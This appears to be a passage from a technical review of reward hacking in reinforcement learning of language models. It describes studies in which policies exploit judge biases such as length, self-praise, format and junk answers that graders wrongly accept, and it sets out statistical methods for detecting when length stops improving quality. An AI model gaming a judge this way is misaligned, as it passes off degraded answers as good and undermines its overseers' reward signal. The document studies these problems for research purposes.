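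Answer keys can also reveal when extra words make a response worse in a way that a judge overlooks. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages against a judge and compared one checkpoint with the model it started from. The checkpoint scored 13.2 points higher on a programming benchmark and 8.8 points higher on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but 24 to 38 points lower on questions that ask for a short phrase from a passage.

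The model still found the right phrase about as often, but it now put the phrase in a sentence, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. These benchmarks use F1, which combines the share of the correct words that an answer includes with the share of the answer's words that are correct. If the right answer is "New Delhi" and the model adds twelve other words, only two of its fourteen words are correct, and its F1 falls from 1 to 0.25.

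A person asking the question might prefer the full sentence, but a program that copies the phrase into a database needs only the phrase. The judge had rewarded fuller replies in conversation, and the policy also produced them on this task, where even one extra sentence made the answer less useful. Raj and colleagues also moved the model's parameters further in the direction that training had taken them, which increased the loss on these questions by another 36% on average.

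## Which judge preferences a policy finds, and when

An ordinary judge has many preferences at once, so when its score drifts away from quality, it is hard to tell which preference the policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a preference themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges built on the same model. One grades the answer against a rubric, and the other checks only whether the answer shows one chosen feature. The policy's reward is

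$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is worth half the scale. Recording the two parts separately shows how much of a rising reward comes from the bonus.

"Clean" means only that the score contains no added bonus. The clean judge still has its own biases, possibly including one related to length. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

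### Six of eight runs

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. On each dataset, they did one run for each of four features: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The rewarded words on HealthBench were closing phrases such as "feel free", and the format on VerInstruct was a three-part structure.

Exploitation occurred in six of the eight runs, with the proxy score rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were warm tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these behaviors are so rare in those tasks that the policy would have to train much longer to discover the bonus.

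They then tested the six exploiting policies on a benchmark for the task they had trained on (IFBench for instruction following) and on Arena-Hard:

| Bonus for | VerInstruct runs: IFBench | VerInstruct runs: Arena-Hard | HealthBench runs: HealthBench | HealthBench runs: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Nothing | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
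| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Tone | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

On the task benchmarks, the exploiting policies scored 3.0 to 11.3 points below policies trained without a bonus. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both datasets. The HealthBench policies rewarded for words and tone still finished slightly above the starting model, so exploitation removed most of their gain from training.

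The problem barely showed on Arena-Hard, where the six policies averaged only 0.1 points below those trained without a bonus and three scored higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's AI judge favors some of the same features. Noise may also contribute, since scores near 10 leave little room to fall. But on WritingBench, another general benchmark, all six scored below the policies trained without a bonus.

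### Features that go with success

Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Wang and colleagues count exploitation as starting when both the bonus's share of the reward and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers pass set thresholds.

To explain the spread, they examined the first 60 steps, before exploitation had begun in any run. They counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, and measured whether the feature went with success by an odds ratio: the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. Here is an invented example with 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful answers:

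| Feature | Successful answers with it | Unsuccessful answers with it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 300 words | 40 | 25 | (40/60) ÷ (25/75) = 2.0 |
| Self-praise | 10 | 20 | (10/90) ÷ (20/80) = 0.44 |

A ratio above 1 means that the feature goes with success, and a ratio below 1 means that it goes with failure. These are the real results:

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
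|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, exploitation began sooner for features with higher ratios. Wang and colleagues argue that training on good answers also reinforces the features those answers have, while a feature that mostly appears in poor answers gets little of this reinforcement. However, tone's ratio of 1.02 means it had almost no association with success, so that association can hardly have sped up its exploitation. The results fit better with the idea that a feature's association with failure delays its exploitation.

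Six runs on one small model are weak evidence for either version. If the order were random, both datasets would show this order one time in 36. Only self-praise has a ratio far below 1, so the pattern depends heavily on that feature, which may have started late for some other reason.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They write that the relationship held at every size, but the results at these two sizes weaken the case for it. At both, format on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than words on HealthBench, but exploitation of format began much later. With a bonus of 0.3, the ratios were 0.88 for format and 0.79 for words, and exploitation began at steps 316 and 133. With a bonus of 1.0, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and exploitation began at steps 262 and 70.

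Single runs are also unreliable guides to timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on coding problems with known loopholes and found that runs with identical settings began exploiting the loopholes at different steps. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average. With only one run each, the difference between onsets at steps 68 and 91 could therefore be due to chance, though chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 91 and 460.

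### How often the policy writes the feature

The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is. It is 1 if the feature appears in half of both good and bad answers, and also if it appears in one in a thousand of each. But a policy can learn that a feature increases reward only by writing answers that contain it and receiving the reward.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency by planting habits in the policy instead of preferences in the judge. They used seven existing judges of math answers, most of which accept some kinds of junk as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples that included 14 kinds of junk, each at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They then calculated each kind's exposure, the number of times per step that the policy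 would initially write it and be rewarded:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times a$$

Here 256 is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are this junk, and $a$ is the share of the junk that the judge accepts. Junk that makes up 4% of answers and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 5.1. Junk that makes up 0.3% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of only 0.7, although it is the judge's worse flaw.

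The policy exploited junk in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the junk with the highest exposure, but in only six was this also the junk that the judge accepted most often. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and the policy did not exploit any junk with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 steps. Before the fine-tuning, only 19 of about 175,000 answers contained any of the 14 kinds of junk, and no exploitation occurred in control runs without the planted habits. Rarity is therefore a plausible explanation for CHERRL's two uneventful runs.

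Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems early in training, so GRPO gave an accepted junk answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 relative to its group. On easy problems, where the judges accepted about two-thirds of answers, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

A flaw with high exposure may not stay dominant. In six runs, including some from follow-up experiments, the policy later began producing a second kind of junk, and each time the judge accepted the second kind more often than the first.

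Answers in almost any group vary in length, so a judge's preference for longer answers can affect the advantages from the first training step. Longer answers also tend to be better early in training, so exploitation should start sooner if the pattern in CHERRL holds. This is an inference, because CHERRL did not implant a preference for length, and both studies used features that an answer either has or lacks.

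Length also differs from self-praise in when the harm begins. Self-praise doesn't improve a response, so a policy starts exploiting the judge almost as soon as it discovers the bonus for it. Extra length can improve responses at first, so a policy may respond to a length bonus from the start of training and cause harm only much later, when the added words stop helping.

### How easily the policy can write it

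Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly. With the standard bonus on HealthBench, the rewarded phrases rose from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps. But format on VerInstruct took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues attribute the format's slow spread to its difficulty. When asked directly for each feature, the starting model produced the words in 100% of attempts, the tone in 99%, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%. Only one feature was hard to write, so something else about that run could also explain the slow spread. If difficulty is the cause, it would do little to limit length, because even a small model can write another paragraph.

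### Errors that spread to new questions

A policy can also learn to exploit a judge's mistake on its training questions without repeating the behavior elsewhere. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 runs of their experiment with factual questions and "I don't know" answers, using models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Some graders were AI judges, and others had errors that the researchers placed by hand. For each kind of error, they divided its effect on new questions by its effect on the 750 training questions. A ratio of 0 means the effect stays with the individual training questions, and 1 means it carries over fully to new ones.

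| What the grader does | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepts particular wrong answers more than other judges do | 0.09 |
| Copies a strict judge's rejections of correct answers | 0.26 |
| Accepts most long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

If a judge accepts "1912" as the answer to one question, the model can memorize that answer, but doing so doesn't help with other questions. A rule carries over to new questions if the model can recognize when it applies, either from the kind of question or from the form of the answer.

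A model can learn the rule from a few examples. Yue and Vance took a grader about as lenient as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. On new questions, the Llama model refused to name 5% of the former capitals it had known if the grader had accepted all twelve answers, and 90% if the grader had rejected them all. Models trained with strict judges still knew most of the capitals they refused to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", those models named at least 90% of them correctly.

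### Implanted preferences for length

The grader that accepted long wrong answers comes close to an implanted length bias. It accepted correct answers of any length and 80% of wrong answers with at least five words. In all eight runs, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions. The scale was tiny, with answers capped at 32 tokens, but the result supports the idea that a policy can learn to write more on any question.

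Writing more sometimes helped. Training with OLMo as the judge led Llama to answer in full sentences, and on one dataset its average answer grew from 15 to 29 characters. Among the questions it still answered, it corrected 34% of those it had previously got wrong, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance read fourteen of the changed answers and found that most were plain corrections of a year or a place, though the grading was generous in a few cases.

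A reward for length alone is less dependable. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) used one with PPO, and the gold score did not rise steadily. The score rose reliably when the reward combined length and relevance, but not when it used relevance alone. By contrast, Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward, which improved answers in their experiments, had a target length.

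Lamparth and colleagues implanted the opposite preference, a penalty for length. The penalty shortened answers but made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

Other researchers have planted preferences in a reward model's training data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) planted a preference for longer answers to test a method of finding biased labels. It made the longer answer the winner in a fifth of 15,000 comparisons, which reversed only 6.56% of all the labels. So in about two-thirds of that fifth, the longer answer had already won or the two answers were the same length.

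Reward models readily learn such patterns. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a flattering opening to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. A standard reward model trained on this data lost 11.4 points of accuracy on similar test questions when the opening appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers.

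## Measuring feature-quality correlations across checkpoints

To find out when extra length stops helping, researchers have to measure its relation to quality again at every checkpoint.

### The procedure

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that training does not use, and keep the same prompts for every checkpoint.
2. Have each checkpoint write several answers to every prompt, always with the same sampling settings and length limit.
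3. Count the features of each answer, such as words, claims and headings.
4. Score each answer with both the training judge and the gold judge.
5. For each prompt at each checkpoint, calculate the correlation between the feature and the gold score among the answers to that prompt, then average over prompts. Do the same with the proxy score.
6. Find a confidence interval by bootstrapping: draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each prompt together, and recalculate the average. The middle 95% of a thousand such averages is the interval. Using the same draws for every checkpoint also gives an interval for the change between any two.

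Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used a similar design to predict how a policy would respond to a change in its reward model. Before training resumed, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and calculated the covariance between each feature and the scores, prompt by prompt. (Covariance is correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations.)

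With 16 answers, the correlation for a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.26, which makes it nearly useless on its own. Averaging over 200 prompts cuts the error to about 0.02, or 0.03 if the true correlation varies a lot between prompts. A fall from +0.20 to +0.10 between checkpoints would then be detectable, but a fall to +0.17 would not. Ten checkpoints would require 32,000 gold grades, which may be why few researchers do this.

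### Four correlations

The same set of graded answers can produce four different correlations between length and quality:

| What it compares | Question it answers | Main source of confusion |
|---|---|---|
| All answers from all checkpoints, pooled | Does length help predict the score of an answer picked at random from the run? | Difficulty of the prompt, stage of training |
| Checkpoint averages | Did length and quality rise and fall together during the run? | Everything else that changed during training |
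| Different prompts at one checkpoint | Does this policy do better on the prompts that it answers at length? | Difficulty of the prompt |
| Answers to one prompt at one checkpoint | When this policy answers this prompt, are its longer answers better? | Other features that come with length |

Strictly speaking, only a change in the last of these is decoupling. The others can change, or even have the opposite sign, without decoupling.

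### Simpson's paradox

Here are three invented answers to an easy question and three to a hard one:

| Question | Words | Gold score | Words, minus question's mean | Gold score, minus question's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0.7 | −100 | −0.1 |
| Easy | 200 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 300 | 0.9 | +100 | +0.1 |
| Hard | 400 | 0.3 | −100 | −0.1 |
| Hard | 500 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 600 | 0.5 | +100 | +0.1 |

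Within each question, every extra hundred words adds 0.1 to the score. But across all six answers the correlation between length and score is −0.63, because the hard question gets longer answers and lower scores. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Subtracting each question's mean, as in the last two columns, removes the difference between the questions, and the correlation becomes +1.

Difficulty causes the same problem in real data. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), incorrect responses were significantly longer than correct ones for all four combinations of model and dataset. Extra length might have introduced errors, or hard questions might have led to both long responses and errors. To separate these explanations, the researchers sampled ten responses per question and examined response lengths on the questions a model always answered correctly.

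Sometimes the correlation disappears within groups instead of reversing. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared models' confidence in their answers with the faithfulness of their written reasoning. The correlation was −0.97 across language averages and −0.01 among items in the same language. A cause that acts on a whole language would produce this pattern. Similarly, if a policy learns more medicine while its answers get longer, length and quality could correlate strongly across checkpoint averages but not among answers from the same checkpoint.

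Subtracting each prompt's mean over the whole run does not solve this second problem. Suppose a policy answers one prompt twice at step 0, with 100 words (gold score 0.42) and 200 words (0.38), and twice at step 100, with 300 words (0.62) and 400 words (0.58). The shorter answer is better at both checkpoints. Yet after subtracting the prompt's overall mean, length and score still correlate at +0.79, because both rose between the checkpoints. To measure decoupling, researchers have to subtract the mean for each prompt at each checkpoint, which requires at least two answers per prompt at each checkpoint.

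### Why training depends on answers to the same prompt

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also determine which features spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in a feature's average over one update is

$$\Delta \bar{f} = \text{Cov}(\omega, f)$$

where $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplies an answer's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes under natural selection.

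Suppose four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words are equally likely, and an update multiplies their probabilities by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The covariance between length and these factors is 17.5, which equals the rise in average length from 250 to 267.5 words. An update can't change how often a prompt comes up, so the factors average 1 for every prompt, and differences between prompts don't contribute to the covariance.

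Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a user's hint in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. Adding up the estimated covariances, update by update, closely reproduced the rise in hint-following.

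GRPO raises the probability of higher-scoring answers, so a feature's covariance with the proxy score indicates which way the feature is heading. In the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues edited reward models and calculated each feature's covariance with the resulting change in score. This covariance accounted for 84% of the variation in how length responded over the next 200 steps. Length's covariance with the gold score indicates whether longer answers are better, but training against the proxy does not take this into account.

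### What the within-prompt results measure

Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each prompt's mean across checkpoints in their medical run with the strong judge. Across 500 prompts at eight checkpoints (4,000 data points), answer length had a correlation of +0.525 with the share of presence-based criteria met. For absence-based criteria, which penalize faults, the correlation was −0.005. Among the presence-based criteria, the correlation was +0.421 for safety disclaimers but only +0.113 for style and format.

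These correlations combine all eight checkpoints, so they can't show whether the relationship changed during training. They are also affected by trends over the run. Length and presence-based credit both rose, and two otherwise unrelated quantities that each correlate at 0.7 with the training step will correlate at 0.49 with each other, so the shared trend could account for most of the +0.525. The share of absence-based criteria met hardly changed, so its correlation with length could be near zero even if the longer answers at each checkpoint had more faults.

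In a similar analysis of 200 prompts, the share of the whole rubric that an answer met had a correlation of +0.183 with its number of false claims and −0.027 with the share of its claims that were false. Answers that met more of the rubric contained more false claims mainly because they made more claims overall.

### A regression that can show a change

With several answers per prompt at each checkpoint, a regression can test directly whether the value of length changes:

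$$G_{ptj} = a_{pt} + b\,L_{ptj} + c\,(t \times L_{ptj}) + \text{error}$$

Here $G_{ptj}$ is the gold score of answer $j$ to prompt $p$ at step $t$, and $L_{ptj}$ is its length in hundreds of words. Each prompt has a separate constant $a_{pt}$ at each checkpoint, which has the same effect as subtracting that group's mean. An extra hundred words at step $t$ adds $b + ct$ to the gold score. If $b$ is 0.04 and $c$ is −0.0002, it adds 0.04 at the start, nothing at step 200, and −0.02 at step 300. A confidence interval for $c$ that lies entirely below zero is evidence of decoupling.

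The formula assumes that the value of length changes linearly over time. Fitting a separate slope at each checkpoint first would show whether this assumption is reasonable.

A negative $c$ has two possible explanations. The relationship between length and quality may be a fixed curve that flattens as answers grow, as in the earlier quadratic example, or the relationship itself may change during training. Adding an $L^2$ term to the regression accounts for the curve. If $c$ then shrinks to zero, the policy has moved along a fixed curve. If $c$ stays negative, a 300-word answer from a late checkpoint gains less from extra words than a 300-word answer from an early one. The regression can separate these explanations only if different checkpoints write some answers of similar length.

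Repeating the regression with the proxy score shows whether the training judge still rewards length after length has stopped helping. A positive proxy slope is a problem only when it is higher than the gold slope. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that a reward can correlate with length even when training makes the policy's answers match those of experts, because length may matter to the experts.

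### Returns to length on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also published the average length and HealthBench score of the same policy at eleven checkpoints. This makes it possible to calculate how much the score rose for each increase in length:

| Part of the run | Change in score | Change in length (characters) | Change in score per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to step 125 | +0.063 | +792 | +0.0080 |
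| Step 125 to 275 | +0.025 | +395 | +0.0063 |
| Step 275 to 375 | +0.014 | +146 | +0.0096 |
| Step 375 to end | −0.006 | +44 | −0.0136 |

The last column falls, rises to its highest value, and then turns negative. Diminishing returns to length alone would make it fall steadily. The column follows the same pattern under a second way of scoring HealthBench, which gives credit for avoiding faults.

Some of this variation is noise. Mahmoud and colleagues' two published evaluations of the starting model gave scores of 0.214 and 0.212. If each score has an error of about 0.003, the return between steps 275 and 375 is uncertain by about 0.003 per hundred characters, so it may not be higher than the return at the start. For the last part of the run, the uncertainty is about 0.010, because dividing by a small change in length magnifies the error. The return is even more erratic over shorter intervals,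 falling from 0.0138 between steps 75 and 125 to 0.0017 over the next 50 steps. Between step 425 and the end, the return is positive because length and score both fell.

Even with better measurement, correlations between features and quality would be confounded with training time. Average length and score correlate at 0.99 across the eleven checkpoints, but step number also correlates with score, at 0.95 over the first ten. The length correlation is therefore weaker evidence that length improves answers than it seems. As the answers grew longer, the policy may also have learned which facts and warnings earn credit, and it might have gained as much by replacing weak sentences as by adding new ones.

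### Narrow ranges and length limits

A correlation can also fall when the value of an extra word hasn't changed. Suppose every extra hundred words adds 0.1 to the gold score, and everything else that affects the score has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 words, length and score correlate at 0.71. If the policy becomes more consistent and the standard deviation shrinks to 25 words, the correlation drops to 0.24. The slope is 0.1 per hundred words in both cases, so researchers should report it alongside the correlation. Random errors by the gold judge also lower the correlation but don't, on average, change the slope.

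Scores can also lose their range. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined eight groups of four answers per judge at step 800 and found that one 8-billion-parameter judge gave nearly constant scores within every group. A correlation with such scores mostly measures noise. The same problem arises when a model always answers a question correctly, because correctness then can't vary with length.

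Length limits also distort the data. When generation stops at the limit, the longest answers all have the same length, and many lack an ending. *SortedRL* (2026) found that longer responses tended to score lower within short stretches of training, and partly attributes this to cutoffs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses were longer than correct ones even well below the maximum length, so cutoffs do not always fully explain the pattern.

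Leaving out answers that reached the length limit is a poor remedy because it removes the longest answers. Raising the limit during evaluation is better. If that is impossible, researchers can at least report the share of answers that reached the limit and be cautious about checkpoints where it is high. In the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues set a 10% threshold for this share and left two of their eight edited reward models out of the main analysis, because 48% and 30% of the policies' answers had reached the limit by step 200.

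### Features that grow together

Longer answers usually have more headings, lists and claims, so a correlation between length and quality may reflect any of these. Regressing quality on several features at once can separate their contributions if the features vary somewhat independently among answers to the same prompt.

This assumes that the effects add up, and Wang and colleagues found that they may not. They removed formatting from 18,537 answers and measured how far the reward model's score fell. Removing headings and bold text lowered it by 0.17 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03. Removing both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum, an interaction that a regression with one coefficient per feature would miss.

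The coefficients can also become less accurate as training continues. Wang and colleagues estimated how much length and four kinds of formatting or closing material contributed to the gap between proxy and gold scores at one checkpoint. They then trained policies against six edited reward models and used the coefficients and the observed changes in the features to rank the policies by estimated growth in the gap. This ranking's correlation with the true one was 0.83 after 25 steps and −0.71 after 200.

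### Noise between runs and checkpoints

Comparing whole runs gives very few data points. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a method that improved accuracy and lengthened answers, and found that accuracy tended to improve more in runs where answers lengthened more. The correlation was 0.92 over three runs with one model and 0.65 over five with another, but neither was statistically significant. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

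To see which problems had improved, the same paper sorted them by accuracy on half of the baseline model's answers and measured the gain on the other half. Using the same answers for both would have made low-scoring problems appear to improve, because some had scored low only by bad luck. A study that identifies prompts where length seems to have stopped helping should likewise confirm the result on new answers.

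Scores can change sharply between neighboring checkpoints. Raychev and colleagues compared policies trained against two versions of a judge that reasoned before choosing, one trained for the task and one used without that training. At step 450, the policy with the trained judge led 577 to 414 in gold rating. Ten steps later, it trailed 502 to 542. A trend over several checkpoints is therefore much stronger evidence than a difference between two.

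### Published measurements

Few published studies come close to this procedure. For any language model, it is hard to find correlations between length and gold score that were measured among answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. Most published correlations between length and score were measured only once. For example, Shen and colleagues found correlations of 0.18 to 0.39 between length and reward-model score, depending on the model they built the reward model from. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tracks a correlation over time in games and simulated control tasks, but between proxy and true reward rather than between a feature and quality. Its detector raises an alarm when that correlation falls more than 0.5 below its expected value.

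In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an earlier paper from the group behind the forecasting study, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report one of the closest results for language models. They measured how much the gap between proxy and gold scores had grown since reinforcement learning began, then removed formatting from the answers to see how much of that growth disappeared. When the policy and the reward model were both built on Qwen, formatting's share of the growth rose from −0.20 at step 100 to +0.35 at step 600. The negative share means that the gold judge initially valued the formatting more than the proxy did. The early figure is less dependable, because the gap had hardly grown by then and dividing by a small number exaggerates the share. The share also doesn't show whether the proxy came to value formatting more or the gold judge came to value it less.

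For length, Wang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at the same step from three runs that differed only in their random seed. This controls for prompt difficulty and training stage, although the three policies may differ in more than length. Gold scores rose slightly with length for Qwen policies and fell for Llama policies. They suggest that Qwen policies used the extra words to elaborate, while Llama policies padded. They report length's contribution to the gap as a single percentage for each pairing of policy and reward model, between 14% and 30%, so the result does not show when the Llama policies' extra words stopped helping.

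The forecasting study provides direct evidence that such relationships can change within a run. Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to give less credit for headings and lists, then measured the covariance between the amount of formatting and the change in score the edit caused. After 400 steps of training against the edited model, they measured it again on the new policy's answers. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the covariance had doubled. With a coefficient of 0.005, it had changed sign, so answers with more formatting now did relatively better under the edited model. Both reward models were fixed, so the change must have come from the policy's answers. But this covariance uses the difference between two proxy scores, and the researchers did not repeat the measurement with the gold score.

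## Locating the point of decoupling

A training run in which longer answers go from helping to hurting may have several turning points, and which one the developer should look for depends on how they plan to use it.

### Three steps that need not coincide

In the earlier quadratic example, an answer of $x$ hundred words has quality $4x - x^2$, and the judge adds two points per hundred words. Suppose that every 100 steps, the policy's answers grow by 100 words and it also learns useful facts that add one point of quality regardless of length.

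| Step | Words | Quality | Slope of quality on length | Undeserved credit gained since step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.00 | +2 | 0 |
| 50 | 150 | 4.25 | +1 | 1 |
| 100 | 200 | 5.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 150 | 250 | 5.25 | −1 | 3 |
| 200 | 300 | 5.00 | −2 | 4 |

The slope reaches zero at step 100, and from then on a shorter answer from the same checkpoint would be better. But average quality keeps rising until step 150, because the benefit of the new facts outweighs the harm from the extra words. If the policy were instead forgetting facts at the same rate, quality would peak at step 50, while longer answers were still better.

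The onset of exploitation depends on the threshold for undeserved credit. It comes at step 50 with a threshold of one point and at step 200, after the gold peak, with a threshold of four. A developer choosing a checkpoint to release needs to know when the gold peak occurs, but the slope matters more for deciding when to start penalizing length.

Different measures also place the onset at different points in real runs. In the weak-judge medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and the panel score at step 250, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The panel already rejected 39% of new credit at the first measurement, so any threshold below 39% would place the onset at that measurement.

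### The smoothed gold peak

The most direct method uses gold scores for every checkpoint and returns a checkpoint with an interval around it:

1. Have the gold judge score each checkpoint's answers to the same prompts.
2. Replace each checkpoint's average with the mean of that average and its two neighbors.
3. Choose the checkpoint with the highest smoothed score.
4. Draw the prompts at random with replacement, recalculate the averages, and repeat steps 2 and 3. The middle 95% of a thousand such peaks is the interval.

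Grading uses the most resources. With 300 prompts and a panel of three models, each grading a response against the whole rubric in one call, a checkpoint takes 900 calls. A 475-step run with a checkpoint every 25 steps takes about 18,000. The run also has to continue past the peak for the decline to be detectable.

Mahmoud and colleagues' scores for the weak-judge medical run show how noise complicates the choice. The smoothed columns are calculated from those scores, using two instead of three at the last step.

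| Step | Panel | Panel, smoothed | HealthBench | HealthBench, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3316 | 0.3294 | 0.2545 | 0.2581 |
| 150 | 0.3578 | 0.3514 | 0.2752 | 0.2741 |
| 200 | 0.3647 | 0.3671 | **0.2925** | 0.2861 |
| 250 | 0.3789 | 0.3710 | 0.2907 | **0.2884** |
| 300 | 0.3693 | **0.3758** | 0.2820 | 0.2858 |
| 350 | **0.3792** | 0.3710 | 0.2847 | 0.2821 |
| 400 | 0.3645 | 0.3678 | 0.2797 | 0.2806 |
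| 450 | 0.3597 | 0.3621 | 0.2773 | 0.2785 |

The panel's highest raw score here is at step 350, only 0.0003 above step 250, which the paper gives as the peak. Smoothing puts the peak at step 300, which scored lower than both of its neighbors. On HealthBench, smoothing moves the peak from step 200 to step 250. Part of that move is an artifact of averaging each score with its neighbors. Scores rose quickly before step 200 and fell slowly afterward, so averaging lowers the score at step 200 more than at step 250.

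Step 250 is a reasonable choice. It has the best smoothed HealthBench score and is within 0.005 of the best smoothed panel score. Answers were four times as long at the end of this run as at the start, so when scores are this close, the earlier checkpoint's answers probably waste less of the reader's time.

The score of the chosen checkpoint will usually be too high, because choosing the maximum favors checkpoints whose scores happened to err upward. The six panel scores from step 200 onward average 0.369, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Suppose true quality stayed at 0.369 and all the variation was noise. The highest of six normally distributed scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above their mean, which gives 0.380. The actual maximum was 0.379, so these scores alone are little evidence that any of the six checkpoints was better than the others. Reporting the maximum could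 overstate both quality and the later decline by about 0.01.

Only errors that differ between checkpoints cause this bias. If the prompts happen to be easy, every checkpoint scores higher and the ranking doesn't change. A simple remedy is to use half of the prompts to choose the checkpoint and report its score on the other half, although each half gives noisier scores.

The bootstrap interval has limits too, because it ignores variation between training runs and inherits any bias of the gold judge.

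Stopping a run while it is in progress also requires deciding how long to wait for a new best score. With the raw panel scores above, stopping after one evaluation without a new best would end training at step 300 and return the checkpoint from step 250. Stopping after two in a row would end training at step 450 and return the checkpoint from step 350, a gain of 0.0003 for 150 more steps of training.

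### Where the slope reaches zero

In the regression described earlier, the slope of gold score on length is $b + ct$, which reaches zero at $t = -b/c$ (step 200 in that example). This is the only method here that locates decoupling in the strict sense. It requires several gold-graded answers per prompt at each checkpoint, so it takes more gold grading than finding the gold peak.

The date can be very uncertain even if the slope is not. Near the crossing,

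$$\text{error in the step} \approx \frac{\text{error in the slope}}{\text{change in the slope per step}}$$

If the slope has a standard error of 0.01 and falls by 0.0002 per step, the estimated point where it crosses zero has a standard error of 50 steps and a 95% interval about 200 steps wide. Waiting until the slope is significantly negative doesn't solve this, because a larger sample of graded answers would reveal the same change earlier.

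A threshold for the fall in a correlation would place the decoupling at yet another step. In the invented example of the swollen calf, the 0.5 threshold that Shihab and colleagues used would raise an alarm only after step 200. The gold score peaks earlier, at step 100, and the correlation between length and gold score also changes sign before step 200.

### CHERRL's onset rule

When researchers have planted the bias themselves, they can measure its exploitation directly. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues locate the onset as follows:

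1. At each step, calculate the average gap between the proxy score and the clean score, which lacks the planted bonus.
2. Among answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99, find the share that show the rewarded feature. Skip steps with fewer than 20 such answers.
3. Smooth both series over five steps.
4. Find the first step at which the gap reaches 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the share reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. The 12 pairs of thresholds give 12 candidate steps.
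5. Report the most common candidate, choosing the earlier one in a tie, along with the range from the earliest to the latest.

The range of candidate dates is as informative as the single date because it shows how much the choice of threshold matters. For self-praise on HealthBench, the range was only steps 460 to 466, so the choice hardly mattered, but for format on VerInstruct it was steps 301 to 443. In all six runs, the most common candidate was within one step of the earliest, so in practice this rule dates the start of a gradual change.

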